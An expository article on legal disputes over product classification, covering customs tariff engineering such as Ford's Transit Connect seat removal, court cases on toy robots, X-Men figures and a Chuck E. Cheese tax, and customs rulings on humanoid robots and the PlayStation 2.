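# Legal disputes over what counts as a robot, an agent or an AI system, and their lessons for AI law

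## How legal classification works and why firms contest it

Legal classification means deciding which legal category a product or activity belongs to. Lawmakers describe a category and attach duties to it, then officials and courts decide what belongs in it. A law's scope definition sets out what the law covers. If a product falls outside that scope, the company has no duties under the law, however closely the product resembles others that are covered. For imports, the category determines the rate of customs duty. In other areas, it determines whether a carmaker needs a permit to run a vehicle on public roads, whether an employer must pay for an audit of its hiring software, or whether a seller may offer a system in the European Union.

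Customs law has an unusually long record of classification disputes. Tariffs list thousands of goods, inventors keep producing goods that no tariff lists, and importers can gain or lose money depending on how their goods are classified. The categories in AI law, such as "AI system" and "high-risk system", are new, and courts have decided few cases about them, so the customs record is a sensible place to start.

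### From a product to a tariff number

Most customs authorities use one international list, the Harmonized System. The World Customs Organization's *What is the Harmonized System (HS)?* reports that the list has more than 5,000 groups of goods, each with a six-digit code, and that more than 200 countries and economies use it. According to the European Commission, the convention behind it took effect in January 1988. *Bears, Backhoes, and Bottle Toppers*, Rabinovitch's survey of one judge's customs decisions, explains that the United States extends the code to eight digits and sets duty rates at that level.

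The first four digits of a tariff code are the heading, and most arguments start there. In *Ford Motor Company v. United States*, Judge Wallach (2019) explained how American courts choose a heading. They apply six General Rules of Interpretation in numerical order. Under the first, the classifier reads the words of the headings together with the legal notes to each section and chapter, and stops if that yields an answer. The Explanatory Notes to the Harmonized System offer guidance but are not binding. The court decides what the words mean, which is a question of law, and whether the goods fit them, which is a question of fact.

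A 2020 case in Rabinovitch's survey shows how the notes affect classification. In Zone Brands imported plastic bottle toppers shaped like Care Bears and Iron Man, and claimed the duty-free heading for toys. A note to the plastics chapter excluded anything that belonged in the toy chapter, so the judge had to consider the toy heading first. A note to the toy chapter excluded kitchenware and similar articles with a utilitarian function. She found that people bought the toppers mainly for their practical function on a juice bottle and that the amusement was incidental, so the toppers remained classified as plastic lids.

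Some tariff headings name a thing and ordinarily cover every form of it, however buyers use it. Others classify goods by their use. For those, American courts ask what buyers chiefly do with goods of that kind, and they consider advertising and buyers' expectations as well as the object itself. Changing a product to move it into a different category is much easier for a firm under a heading that names a thing.

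The importer declares a heading when the goods arrive. An importer who wants certainty beforehand can ask U.S. Customs and Border Protection (Customs) for a binding ruling, which commits the agency's officers to an answer until the agency revokes it. Customs, for example, accepted the heading Heartland By-Products claimed for its sugar syrup, then reversed itself after domestic sugar producers petitioned, as Judge Barnett (2017) recounts in *Ford Motor Co. v. United States*. An importer who disagrees with Customs can protest and, if the protest fails, sue in the Court of International Trade. The judge decides the matter afresh and defers to a Customs ruling only as far as its reasoning is persuasive. Appeals go to the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit.

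### Four responses to an expensive category

The cheapest response is to relabel: leave the product alone and describe it as something else. In the 1980s an importer of "Tell A Story Dolls", cloth figures with flaps that opened like pages, faced a 17.5% duty on dolls. It argued that the figures were toys, which entered free, and won. Another importer tried to have leggings treated as tights in 1992. The judge held that they were trousers, remarking that people at health clubs would not think they were exercising in their underwear. (Toy Biz, a maker of comic-book figures, later fought over the line between dolls and toys.)

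A firm can also add or remove a feature, perhaps only temporarily. Heartland's syrup fell outside a sugar quota if non-sugar solids made up more than 6% of its dissolved solids. The producer added molasses to exceed that figure, and the molasses was removed after import.

A firm can also redesign the product itself to qualify for a more favorable classification, in which case the customer receives the altered product. In *Seeberger v. Farwell* (1891), a manufacturer had mixed 6% cotton into woolen goods because pure wool carried a higher duty, and the Supreme Court accepted the lower rate.

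Finally, a firm can change who does what. One importer brought in gunstocks and arranged for a different importer to bring in the barrels, and in 1892 the Supreme Court refused to charge duty on the stocks as finished guns. But five years later, an appeals court charged duty on stocks and barrels as guns when they came on the same ship for the same importer. Chrysler used a modern version of this approach for its Dodge Sprinter van, which entered the country as a knocked-down kit, according to FleetOwner's *Ford trying to stop 'Chicken Tax'* (2008).

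### Tariff engineering and false declaration

Customs lawyers use the term "tariff engineering" for designing goods to lawfully qualify for a lower duty. The leading early case concerned brown sugar. In 1879 the American duty was higher for lighter sugar, rising from 1.75 cents a pound for the darkest grade to 3.25 cents for the lightest listed, plus a 25 percent surcharge. When the trade adopted the color scale, dark sugar was generally weaker, meaning that it had a lower sugar content. Newer refining methods made color an unreliable measure of strength. The collector at New York believed that producers were darkening strong sugar to reduce the duty, so he began to charge by sugar content instead.

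Justice Bradley ruled for the importers in *Merritt v. Welsh* (1881). He reasoned that Congress had chosen color as the test and could pick another if color had become a bad one. A producer who darkened sugar during manufacture did no wrong "so long as no deception is practised" and customs officers could examine the goods freely. Bradley said that coloring sugar after it was finished might be fraud. Justice Matthews dissented. If painting finished sugar was fraud, he could not see why adding the same needless color earlier, for the same purpose, was innocent.

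Timing also decided the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Citroen* (1912). The duty was 60% on strung pearls and 10% on loose ones. Bernard Citroen imported 37 loose pearls that their buyer had already worn as a necklace abroad. After they arrived, she added six more and had her necklace made up. The Court held that customs officers must classify goods by their condition on entry, even if they were prepared that way specifically to get a lower rate. It made an exception for "disguise or artifice", where an importer makes goods that belong in the higher-duty category look like something else. For this exception, the Court cited an earlier case in which, according to Barnett, an importer had hidden good tobacco in a bale of poor tobacco. Congress had considered a clause in 1909 that would have taxed matched collections of pearls as jewelry, but rejected it.

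The darkened sugar stayed dark and the pearls were actually loose, so neither case dealt with a feature that the maker installs for inspection and removes before the goods leave the port.

### The Ford Transit Connect

The United States put a 25% duty on imported trucks in the 1960s, in retaliation for a European duty on American chicken. The duty on passenger vehicles is 2.5%. Ford planned to import a small van, the Transit Connect, from a plant in Turkey, and in 2008 its manufacturing chief said it would not be difficult to import the vans with seats and then remove them, FleetOwner reported. Ford began doing this in 2009. After a van cleared customs, but before it left the port, a contractor unbolted the rear seat, took out the belts and laid a cargo floor. On some vans it also replaced the rear side windows with solid panels. Removing the seat took less than a minute and laying the floor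 took less than five, according to U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *HQ H220856* (2013). The discarded parts were sent to be shredded or melted, writes Lemieux (2018).

Ford meanwhile kept making the seat cheaper. According to Barnett, it first removed the headrests and the folding mechanism, then four of the seven wires in the seatback, the better fabric and the paint on the exposed metal. Ford considered sending the seats back for reuse, but Turkish customs law prevented it. An engineer at the plant wrote in 2010 that the seats "will be scrapped in US, will not be used anytime", though he added that they still had to meet requirements.

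Customs took almost three years to object. Of 477 finalized entries containing these vehicles between March 2010 and November 2012, Customs did not review 446, and no import specialist physically inspected the goods in the other 31. Customs discovered the practice through a review that was part of one employee's training in Baltimore. In January 2013 it ruled that the vans were cargo vehicles.

Barnett sided with Ford in 2017. He reasoned that the vans had working rear seats when they arrived and that, under *Citroen*, a wish to save duty is immaterial. The Federal Circuit reversed him in 2019. The lower-duty heading covers vehicles "principally designed for the transport of persons", and in Wallach's view, applying the word "designed" requires asking what the maker intended. He conceded that the structure favored Ford, since the van shared its chassis with the Ford Focus car and had windowed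 sliding doors. But the rear seat, which Ford had stripped down to save money, and the bare metal floor behind the front row counted against the company. The evidence of use counted against it even more strongly. Ford built each van to order, sold it as a two-seat cargo van, and had contracted for the removal of every rear seat before it built the vans in question.

Wallach did not decide whether the seats were a disguise. Trade Law Daily's *Ford to Pay $365M to Settle Customs Violations Charges on Cargo Vans* (2024) reports a finding of "artifice", but he expressly left that theory aside in a footnote to the opinion. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's page on the litigation, *Ford Motor Co. v. United States*, describes the decision as a departure from settled principles. The Supreme Court declined to hear Ford's appeal in June 2020. The Customs Law blog post *CAFC Orders U-Turn in Ford Transit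 Case* (2019) says instead that the law of tariff engineering is unchanged. That seems the better reading, because Wallach called this "one of the very limited circumstances" in which a heading that names goods also takes their use into account. The decision does not affect an importer of loose pearls, but under a heading that contains the words "designed for", a part that the maker plans to scrap now carries little weight.

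In March 2024 Ford agreed to pay $365 million. According to Trade Law Daily, about $183.5 million of that was unpaid duty and the rest was penalties, and for five years Ford must request a ruling on certain vehicles it has not imported before. The settlement also covered claims that Ford had understated the value of some vans. It involved no determination of liability, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's announcement, *Ford Motor Company Agrees to Pay $365M to Settle Customs Civil Penalty*. In a statement carried by the broadcaster KVIA, Ford had maintained that it designed the program "to comply with long-standing tariff rules".

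### When a change of category pays

Bradley had already stated the economics in 1881. Every manufacturer, he wrote, shapes goods to avoid high duties if this does not hurt their marketability, or hurts it "less than the duties involved". Let *v* be the value on which Customs charges duty, *H* the higher rate, *L* the lower rate, and *c* the whole cost per unit of changing category, lost sales included. The firm moves when

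*c* < (*H* − *L*) × *v*

The duty rate on Ford's vans was 22.5 percentage points higher if they were classed as cargo vans rather than passenger vehicles. The Truth About Cars' *U.S. Customs Calls Ford's Importing Transit Connect As Passenger Vehicle 'Manipulation'* (2013) gives a price of $23,420. At that value, the duty would be $5,855 for a cargo van and about $586 for a passenger vehicle, so Ford would save roughly $5,270. The real saving was smaller, since the value at the border is normally below the showroom price. Lean Blog's *Muda (Waste) Driven By Government Protectionism* (2009) quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that fitting and removing seats and windows cost "hundreds of dollars per van". Even at $900, the work would have saved money on any van worth more than $4,000 at the border.

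That sum leaves out the chance that Customs objects. Write *D* for the duty saved, and suppose that with probability *p* Customs later collects *D* after all, plus a penalty of *k* times *D*. On average the firm still gains if

*c* < *D* × [1 − *p*(1 + *k*)]

Ford's settlement implies a *k* of roughly 1, but the estimate is imprecise because the settlement also covered valuation claims. *Ford says it could face $1.3 billion in new penalties* (Shepardson, 2021) reports that three years earlier Customs was seeking $181 million in further duties and considering a penalty of $652 million to $1.3 billion. That would have made *k* between 3.6 and 7.2. With a conversion cost of $500 and the $5,270 saving, the maneuver pays on the settlement's terms if the chance of detection is below about 45%. With the largest penalty Customs was considering, the chance would have to be below 11%. The 446 unreviewed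 entries suggest that the chance looked small at the time, although Customs could also go back over earlier imports once it noticed.

The first inequality also accounts for disputes that stopped. Dolls and toys now share a duty-free provision in the American tariff and, as Rabinovitch observes, importers have little incentive to argue over which is which. Outside customs the saving may be an audit or a permit avoided, which is harder to price, but the firm makes the same comparison. (Economists have a fuller theory of where lawmakers should draw lines.)

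### Two senses of "agent"

Some disputes arise because a word has two established meanings. For software, the important example is "agent". In ordinary use, an agent is something that acts with some independence. Programmers use the word this way for a program that receives a goal, such as booking a trip, and chooses the steps itself. In the law of agency, an agent is someone who acts on another's behalf and can bind them. A sales agent who signs a contract within her authority commits her employer to it, even if she followed a script and exercised no judgment.

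A system can be an agent in one sense but not the other. A robot vacuum cleaner finds its own way around a room but makes no legal commitments for anyone. An online order form follows fixed rules, yet the shop that uses it will struggle to disown the sales it confirms. Agents in the law of agency are traditionally people, who can agree to the role and owe duties in it, so calling a program an "agent" in a brochure does not make it one in law.

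A dispute can therefore be about either meaning of "agent", and each requires different evidence. If a statute covers systems that act independently, the parties will argue about what the program decides without a human. If a customer wants a company to honor a promise that its software made, they will argue about authority, which depends on whom the program was acting for, what that party had allowed it to do, and what the customer could reasonably believe. A company that proves its software only follows rules may fall outside the statute but still be liable to the customer.

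## Toy robots, mutant figures and a mechanical band in American courts

American courts were deciding whether machines were alive, human or able to perform long before anyone asked whether software could be an agent. Tariff and tax statutes used words such as "animate", "doll" and "performance", and importers and restaurant owners went to court over their meaning because it affected how much they owed.

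### Animate objects

Under the Tariff Act of 1930, metal toys that were "figures or images of animate objects" were taxed at a lower rate than toys in the catch-all category. An early dispute concerned Dinky Toys, small metal vehicles with drivers fixed in place. Holt (1988), in *How E.T. Got through Customs*, reports that the importer wanted to pay 25% and Customs charged 70%. The court sided with Customs in 1952 because each toy was part person and part vehicle. It also defined an animate object as a person or an animal, as opposed to benches, trees and fences. Judges still used that definition in the 1980s.

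Six years later the toy company Louis Marx disputed the duty on a "Mechanical Walking Robot". Customs had charged 50%, and the company claimed the rate should be 35%. Chief Judge Oliver's opinion in *Marx v. United States* (1958) describes the sample as having a flimsy wire coil across the top, a meter and a clock painted on the front, and a metal claw on each side. Winding its spring with a key made the toy move forward as if walking. Both sides agreed that it was mostly metal and ran on a spring, so the court only had to decide whether it was a figure of an animate object.

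The importer's lawyer, a Mr. Glad, told the judges that a robot was "a synthetic man". When Oliver asked whether the robot that the toy represented was an animate object, Glad replied that a robot was "an imitation of an animate object". This answer did not help his case, because the tariff covered images of living things, and his answer made the toy an image of an imitation of one.

Oliver based his decision on dictionaries. Webster's defined a robot as an automatic device that does what people ordinarily do, or that seems to work with almost human intelligence. Funk & Wagnalls called it an automaton that does hard work. Both defined "animate" as living. He concluded that a robot was "a mere automaton" and that a toy simulating one was not a figure of an animate object, so the duty stayed at 50%. Webster's also gave "lively" as a meaning of "animate", which might have suited a walking toy.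 Oliver quoted that meaning without discussing it and relied on the 1952 definition to decide which sense applied.

Slate's *What the history of robotics law says about its future* (2016), a popular summary by the law professor Ryan Calo, retells the case differently. It describes the cheaper category as dolls and says the court distinguished a robot, which represents a human, from a toy that represents only a robot. The opinion does not mention dolls, and Oliver said that a robot is not alive, but never that it represents a human.

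Marx returned to court in 1971 over wind-up watermelons, bananas and ears of corn that had faces and hopped on long feet. The company wanted to pay a 24% duty instead of 41%. According to Holt, the court found the hopping "highly amusing" but held that only figures of living beings, meaning humans or animals, qualified for the lower rate.

A few months later, in *Lewis Galoob Co. v. United States* (1971), Judge Maletz of the U.S. Customs Court considered the duty on a battery-operated "Swivel-O-Matic astronaut" from Japan. Customs had charged 35%, and the importer claimed the rate should be 21%. The toy's name suggested a person in a spacesuit, and it had a human face painted inside the head. But the head and waist could turn full circle, and two guns came out of the chest and fired. Maletz reasoned that no living being can do these things, and that the position of the head ruled out a human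 body inside. Despite the face and the name, he called the toy a robot, quoting Oliver's description of robots, and rejected the importer's claim.

An exaggerated figure could still qualify, however. In 1974 the court accepted "Mister Egg Head", a metal fireman on wheels whose tongue always stuck out, as a caricature of a human being. Holt reports that the duty fell from 31% to 18.5%.

Kamar imported stuffed E.T. toys from Taiwan in 1982, and Customs charged 13.6% duty on them as miscellaneous toys. They could have entered duty-free under a program for developing countries if they counted as figures of animate objects. The government argued that "animate" covered only humans and real animals. In *Kamar International Inc. v. United States*, Judge DiCarlo (1986) disagreed. He observed that, on the government's reading, a stuffed Captain Kirk from *Star Trek* would qualify and a stuffed Mr.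 Spock would not, although they differed mainly in Spock's pointed ears and lack of emotion. E.T. had eyes, hands and feet, and was a living being in the story.

The government also complained that Customs officers could not be expected to know the biology of fictional characters. DiCarlo pointed out that they had already considered it in 1979, when they classified Chewbacca and the Jawas of *Star Wars* as animate. He left the earlier robot cases in place, and under his reading an imaginary animal could be animate but a robot could not.

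By then Congress had passed a law, effective in January 1983, that created a category for "toy figures of inanimate objects." The law oddly defined these as certain imaginary creatures, including those with mainly unearthly features. The 1984 duty was 10.9% on these figures and 17.5% on animate ones, so an importer of E.T. toys now had reason to call E.T. inanimate. The new category excluded robots, even those with humanoid features. Holt found no recorded explanation for the change. A Congressional Research Service employee told her he suspected a toy lobbyist, but she thought the proposal might have come from the U.S. trade representative's office.

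### The X-Men and "only human beings"

When the United States adopted its version of the Harmonized System in 1989, the word "dolls" in the tariff became "dolls representing only human beings". Under the old wording, courts had treated even G.I. Joe soldiers as dolls. Toy Biz imported figures of Marvel Comics characters from China in 1993 and 1994, and Customs classified them as dolls, with a duty of 12%. The company used the new wording to argue that they were toys representing "animals or non-human creatures (for example, robots and monsters)", which had a duty of 6.8%.

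Toy Biz relied on an explanatory note that put non-human creatures in the toy heading even if they had "predominantly human physical characteristics". The note gave angels, robots, devils and monsters as examples. The company argued that one non-human feature was therefore enough to put a figure in that heading, and pointed to its figures' claws, tentacles and wings.

Customs replied that a heading naming a thing covers all its forms. The figures had heads, eyes, muscles and, with few exceptions, legs, as well as a sex, a race and a nationality. Customs cited Professor X's wheelchair and said that a few claws or robotic arms came nowhere near making the characters nonhuman.

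Judge Ridgway of the U.S. Court of International Trade first considered the dispute in *Toy Biz, Inc. v. United States* (2000). She adopted the test that Customs already used, under which a figure was not a doll if it had a feature that a casual observer would find both obvious and clearly non-human. But the parties disagreed about how an observer would interpret particular features. The government argued, for instance, that Robot Wolverine's mechanical arm could be a human's prosthesis. Ridgway therefore refused to decide without further evidence.

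The parties then narrowed the dispute. Toy Biz withdrew five figures, among them Daredevil, the Punisher and Peter Parker, and the government conceded five others, including Robot Wolverine.

Judge Barzilay decided the rest in the U.S. Court of International Trade's *Toy Biz, Inc. v. United States* (2003). She read "only" as "exclusively" and held that "representing" a human must mean more than resembling one. The toy heading covered whatever the doll heading did not, so a figure could not belong in both. If resemblance were enough, an angel with a human body would fit the doll heading as well as the toy heading, where the note had placed it. A doll therefore had to embody a human being and nothing else, so a single non-human feature disqualified it.

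Barzilay found that the X-Men figures were not dolls. Most had at least one non-human feature, popular culture knew the characters as mutants, and Toy Biz sold them as mutants. A figure such as Longshot, a fair-haired young man with knives, looked human, but the story on the package presented the character as non-human.

The two judges drew opposite conclusions from nearly the same marketing phrase. The company had described mutants as "people born with 'x-tra' power". Ridgway thought this supported classifying the figures as dolls, since the company called them people, while Barzilay took it to show that they were more than people. She added that a maker could not avoid the doll heading merely by calling a toy non-human, but that the public already knew these characters as mutants.

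Some of her results are hard to defend on the figures alone. Kingpin is a large man in a suit, with no superhuman powers. Barzilay acknowledged that dolls can be caricatures, but held that Kingpin's odd proportions, together with the Spider-Man story, meant that he did not represent a human being. She called Mole Man "truly a close call". Customs had also struggled to draw the line, classifying a troll as a toy and an elf as a doll. The only item that Barzilay left at 12% was Jumpsie, a battery-operated figure of a girl that jumped on a trampoline.

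In *Toy Biz, Inc. v. United States* (2001), Toy Biz argued before the U.S. Court of International Trade that Silver Samurai, a figure in metallic armor, was not a doll even if it represented a human, because it was the modern equivalent of a tin soldier and tin soldiers were not dolls. Judge Ridgway rejected this argument because the figure had a name, a personality and movable joints, but she did not rule that it represented a human. Judge Barzilay later held that the X-Men assortments containing Silver Samurai were not dolls, so the figure entered at the lower duty rate.

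The dispute produced four opinions. The duty rates at issue differed by 5.2 percentage points, or $52 on every $1,000 worth of figures. Barzilay noted in a footnote that her ruling might matter only for past imports, because dolls and other toys were both duty-free by 2002.

### Arguments that followed the rate

| Toy and year of decision | Importer's claim | Duty claimed | Duty charged by Customs | Winner |
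|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinky Toys, 1952 | Animate | 25% | 70% | Customs |
| Walking robot, 1958 | Animate | 35% | 50% | Customs |
| Hopping melons, 1971 | Animate | 24% | 41% | Customs |
| Swivel-O-Matic, 1971 | Animate | 21% | 35% | Customs |
| Mister Egg Head, 1974 | Animate | 18.5% | 31% | Importer |
| E.T., 1986 | Animate | 0% | 13.6% | Importer |
| X-Men figures, 2003 | Not human | 6.8% | 12% | Importer |

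Every importer argued for the category with the lower duty, and the arguments reversed when the rates did. When toy figures of living things were taxed at a lower rate, one importer stressed a robot's likeness to a man. Another importer stressed the claws on its figures after the rate for human figures became the higher one. Customs also reversed its position. It had refused to treat a robot with a painted human face as a living figure, but three decades later it argued that a figure of a man with a robotic arm represented a human.

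These disputes were mostly about how to describe finished toys, not about tariff engineering, but importers could sometimes have changed a toy's classification by redesigning it. In 1988 the court refused to treat "Super Smurfs" as animate because each came with an accessory such as a skateboard or a car. Holt reports that Customs conceded that Smurfs without accessories were animate. An importer could presumably have obtained that classification by leaving out the accessory.

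### Can a mechanical band perform?

The Maryland dispute concerned a tax on restaurants. Counties could tax receipts from food and drink at a "roof garden, cabaret or similar place" that furnished a performance. The statute exempted places without dancing where the only entertainment was mechanical music, radio or television. Chuck E. Cheese restaurants had life-sized mechanical puppets that put on a pre-programmed show every few minutes. The Comptroller, the state's tax collector, said this was a performance.

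The Comptroller lost at every stage. In *Comptroller of Treasury v. Family Entertainment Centers of Essex, Inc.* (1987), Judge Weant of the Court of Special Appeals of Maryland started from a dictionary definition of a performance as a formal exhibition of skill or talent. He added that the word implied human input, with room for "spontaneous imperfections". He reasoned that a pre-programmed robot could do a menial task, but it had no skill and left no room for human error, so it could no more perform music than a jukebox could.

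Earlier Maryland cases complicate this reasoning, because they did not always treat live music as a performance. In *Comptroller of Treasury v. Mandel, Lee, Goldstein, Burch Re-election Committee* (1977), two organists took turns playing at a political fundraiser for about 7,000 people, most of whom could not see the instrument. The organists had skill and could make mistakes, yet Maryland's highest court found no performance. A 1982 decision reached the same result for a seven-piece band playing background music. Human skill was therefore not enough, and the setting mattered. The 1977 court had also said that "performance" should mean what the public takes it to mean. Families watching puppets sing on a stage might well have called it a performance, but Weant did not address this.

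The exemption for mechanical music offered a narrower ground for exempting the puppets. According to *Robots as Legal Metaphors* (Calo, 2017), the state's Tax Court thought the legislature would have exempted such puppets had they existed when it wrote the statute. This argument doesn't depend on a theory of what robots can do, but it stretches the text somewhat, since the exemption covered mechanical music "alone" and the puppets also moved.

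Weant's argument from spontaneity is weak when applied to present machines. A generative music system can compose a different song for each audience and make mistakes that nobody planned, so the program of a robot band that used one would leave room for surprise. But Weant wrote of *human* flaws and described performance as a way to measure human skill. On that reading, an improvising robot still does not perform, however spontaneous it is. In 1987 both conditions led to the same result, because the puppets had neither unpredictability nor human skill.

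A court would now have to choose between unpredictability and human skill as the test, though neither has much to do with why a county would tax a cabaret. Under the first test, a restaurant could start owing tax after a software update, and could stop owing it by saving one night's output and replaying it. Under the second, the skill must presumably be exercised during the show, since a jukebox also plays the work of skilled musicians. A hidden puppeteer's skill would therefore count, but not the programmers'.

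In Judge Zarnoch's *Carbond, Inc. v. Comptroller of the Treasury* (2020), a later owner tried to avoid the same Maryland tax on refrigerator-sized gaming devices with spinning wheels and lights. The owner argued that they were indistinguishable from Instant Bingo machines because players needed no skill, according to the Sales Tax Institute's *Electronic Gaming Devices Properly Taxed as Games of Entertainment in Maryland*. The court taxed them as "games of entertainment", noting that they had no Instant Bingo license. Describing a machine differently does little to help an owner who lacks the license on which the category depends.

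### Calo's criticism of the judges

In *Robots in American Law*, Calo (2016) examined half a century of cases and concluded that jurists generally have poor and increasingly outdated views about robots. For a later article on how judges use the word when no robot is involved, he searched headnotes, the summaries that lawyers attach to published decisions, and found that "robot" almost always meant a person without discretion. In a 1950 case, for example, a girl who could not drive crashed a Jeep while following a boy's directions. The court upheld a verdict in her favor, reasoning that she had controlled the car as if she were a robot and that the boy was really the driver.

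Calo worries that this view will mislead courts when machines behave in ways their makers did not foresee. In his example, a car programmed to experiment with energy efficiency starts its own engine in a closed garage to recharge the battery, and the fumes kill the owner. Criminal law usually requires intent and tort law requires foreseeable harm, so a judge who assumes that every robot only carries out its maker's instructions may look for a culpable person where there is none.

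The toy and puppet cases give this thesis limited support. Calo concedes that the judges' picture was "relatively accurate" for the robots they had seen, so the Stanford CIS headline *Legal Analysis Finds Judges Have No Idea What Robots Are* is an overstatement. Better engineering knowledge would not have changed the result in 1958, because a robot that plans its own route is still not alive. Vice, reporting on Calo's work, called the Chuck E. Cheese definition fairly innocuous for that one case. Judges could also adapt when they needed to. In 1989 a court let a salvage team establish possession of a deep shipwreck through a remotely operated submarine, instead of requiring the usual method of sending divers or raising the wreck.

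Neil Richards, a law professor, and William Smart, a roboticist, argue that courts should treat robots as programmable tools and avoid the opposite mistake, the "Android Fallacy" of treating a machine differently because it looks like a person. Maletz avoided it when he gave no weight to the painted face. Calo answers that a programmed machine can still behave in unexpected ways. The two positions are compatible, because a robot can be a tool with no claim to be treated as a person and still do something its owner could not have predicted.

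Calo's concern does apply to the way definitions pass from case to case. Oliver based his account of robots on two dictionaries and one wind-up toy. Maletz repeated it in 1971 for a battery-powered machine, and in 1986 DiCarlo treated the point as settled. This did no harm while the question was whether a toy represented something alive. But if a court used the phrase "mere automaton" to interpret a statute about who controls a machine, it would be relying on a description nobody had tested for that purpose.

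## How customs authorities classify humanoid robots and programmable machines

The toy cases depended on whether a figure represented something alive. When working robots began to be imported into the United States, Customs classified them mainly by their purpose and paid little attention to their human shape. Many tariff headings for machines name a function, so a robot built for one job is usually easy to classify. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The tariff classification of a robot vacuum cleaner* (2026) used the ordinary heading for vacuum cleaners, although the machine also mopped. Three months later, *The tariff classification of a portal robot handling unit from Austria* (2026) placed a robot that loads and unloads workpieces among lifting and handling machines. Humanoid robots are harder to classify because makers sell them for many jobs and owners can program them for more.

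### A robot for museums

In December 2008, Engineered Arts, a company in Cornwall, asked U.S. Customs and Border Protection to classify RoboThespian, a humanoid robot 1.7 meters tall with an aluminum frame, a clear plastic shell and 31 moving axes. It was meant for museums and science centers, where visitors would pick a topic on a touch screen and the robot would give a talk. In *Tariff classification and country of origin for a humanoid robot* (2009), the agency considered headings for toys, fairground amusements, shop-window automatons, demonstration apparatus, and machines not specified elsewhere.

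They rejected the toy heading because the robot's power to amuse was incidental to its teaching, a test the Care Bears bottle toppers later failed. They also rejected the fairground heading, which Customs had used in 1997 for the robots in Disney's Pirates of the Caribbean and Hall of Presidents. The presidents had some educational content too, but officials distinguished Disney's robots because they were for amusement parks only, and a video of the presidents showed no sign that they interacted with the audience.

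That left heading 9023, which covers apparatus "designed for demonstrational purposes" and "unsuitable for other uses". Customs looked up "demonstrate" in a dictionary, decided that a robot giving talks about robotics met the definition because it pointed out information, and let RoboThespian in free of duty. The evidence that it was unsuitable for other uses was a company email saying the robot was "aimed solely at the science education sector". Customs had no sample to examine. A machine that could move, talk and answer a touch screen could presumably have greeted hotel guests as well, so the classification depended heavily on the maker's account of its market.

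### Pepper and the test for a computer

SoftBank sought the same heading, 9023, for Pepper, a wheeled humanoid with a tablet on its chest that analyzes voices and facial expressions and talks to people. The company said it had sold Pepper explicitly for demonstrations and tours, and compared it with RealCare Baby, a robotic infant that Customs had accepted under that heading. SoftBank's own forecast gave this claim less support. About half the units it would deliver in the next year would run one of two programs for attracting or greeting customers, a quarter would be used to develop new applications, and a quarter would go to academic users, including high schools in San Francisco and Boston.

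U.S. Customs and Border Protection took more than two years to issue its answer, *Request for Internal Advice on Tariff Classification of the SoftBank PEPPER Robot* (2020). It rejected heading 9023, which covers equipment designed for demonstration, because Pepper could do much more than demonstrate. Any business could use it to greet people, and users could write new applications for it. Officials had also found an online video in which Pepper helped a shopper compare coffee makers.

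SoftBank argued in the alternative that Pepper was a computer, or in tariff language an "automatic data processing machine". A digital machine meets that definition, in Note 5(A) to the machinery chapter, if it can do four things:

1. store the program it runs and at least the data that the program immediately needs;
2. be freely programmed to suit the user's requirements;
3. perform arithmetical computations that the user specifies;
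4. run, without human intervention, a program that requires it to change its execution by logical decision along the way.

Customs said it did not know enough about Pepper's proprietary software to apply this test. It did not need to, because Note 5(E) separately covers any machine that contains a computer and performs "a specific function other than data processing". Such a machine goes under the heading for that function or, if there is none, under a residual heading. Pepper's cameras, motors and speakers worked together to imitate a person talking. Customs therefore chose heading 8479, for machines with individual functions not specified elsewhere, and described Pepper's function as "mimicking human speech and expressions as prompted".

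Customs found Pepper too versatile for the demonstration heading and too specialized for the computer heading. These findings can both be right, since a robot may have many uses and still do something besides process data. But the function that Customs named describes Pepper only partly. It fits a robot greeting shoppers, but much less well one that high school students would use to learn computer science. SoftBank had objected that a residual heading is available only when no more specific heading applies. Customs accepted that rule but found that no more specific heading covered Pepper.

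### The PlayStation 2 as a computer

Sony had already argued in Europe that the PlayStation 2 was a computer. The European Community charged no duty on computers, but it charged 1.7% on video game consoles in 2001, 1.1% in 2002 and 0.6% in 2003, according to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Sony Computer Entertainment Europe Ltd v Revenue and Customs* (2006). Sony estimated that it had overpaid about €50 million in duty on the PlayStation 2.

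Sony applied to British customs for the computer heading in August 2000. Officials refused in October, saying that users could not freely program the console and that it therefore failed the second part of the test. Sony replied that users could program it using BASIC, a simple programming language, and Linux, an operating system, according to the High Court of Justice's judgment in *Sony Computer Entertainment Europe Ltd. v Customs and Excise* (2005). A version of BASIC called YABASIC came on a disc in the box, along with several games and videos.

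Sony won on programmability. In May 2001, British officials learned that the committee of national customs experts advising the European Commission considered the console freely programmable. They could no longer defend their reason for refusing the computer heading, so they allowed Sony's appeal and issued a ruling under that heading in June.

That ruling lasted seven weeks. In February, after watching Sony demonstrate the console, the same committee had decided that it belonged with video games even though it was programmable. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 1400/2001* (2001) lists programming in YABASIC among the console's capabilities, alongside playing DVDs and CDs, but classifies it as a game console because games gave it its "essential character".

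Sony persuaded the EU's Court of First Instance to annul the regulation in September 2003, but on a narrow ground. The Commission had relied on a rule that classifies composite goods by the material or component that gives them their essential character, and the court held that the rule did not extend to functions. The court did not support Sony on the choice of heading. Both sides accepted that the PlayStation 2 passed the four-part test, but the judges held that it could still be classified as a video game. They drew on earlier cases holding that pyjamas are still classified as pyjamas even if someone could wear them for another purpose. Sony configured, imported and sold the console mainly for games.

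The dispute also reached the committee that oversees the Harmonized System, where Japan took up Sony's case. The World Customs Organization's *Classification of the "PlayStation 2 (PS2)"* (2003) sets out Japan's argument that the console's only function was data processing, and that playing games and films was just processing different files. Japan compared the console with a Vaio personal computer, whose processor ran at 333 MHz against the console's 300, and reported that an American supercomputing center had built a supercomputer out of 70 PlayStations. It also objected to classifying electronics by their marketing, because sellers and users can change how a product is presented and used.

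Most delegates answered that being programmable did not automatically make a machine principally a computer. They pointed to the advertising, the game controller in the box and the design for use with a television. The committee had first voted 39 to 5 for the video game heading, and in November 2003 it voted for that heading again, by 28 to 9. It based the decision on a legal note that excludes toys and games from the machinery section. In 2005 it deleted an explanatory note that had helped Sony by excluding any machine that passed the computer test from the video game heading.

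Japan was right that the hardware alone could not settle the classification. The deciding fact was that the console was "essentially sold and purchased for playing video games", as the World Customs Organization's secretariat had stated two years earlier in *Classification of DVD Drives and DVD Players, Including Game Players* (2001). A seller can rewrite an advertisement cheaply, but Sony could hardly have stopped presenting the PlayStation as a games machine without losing sales.

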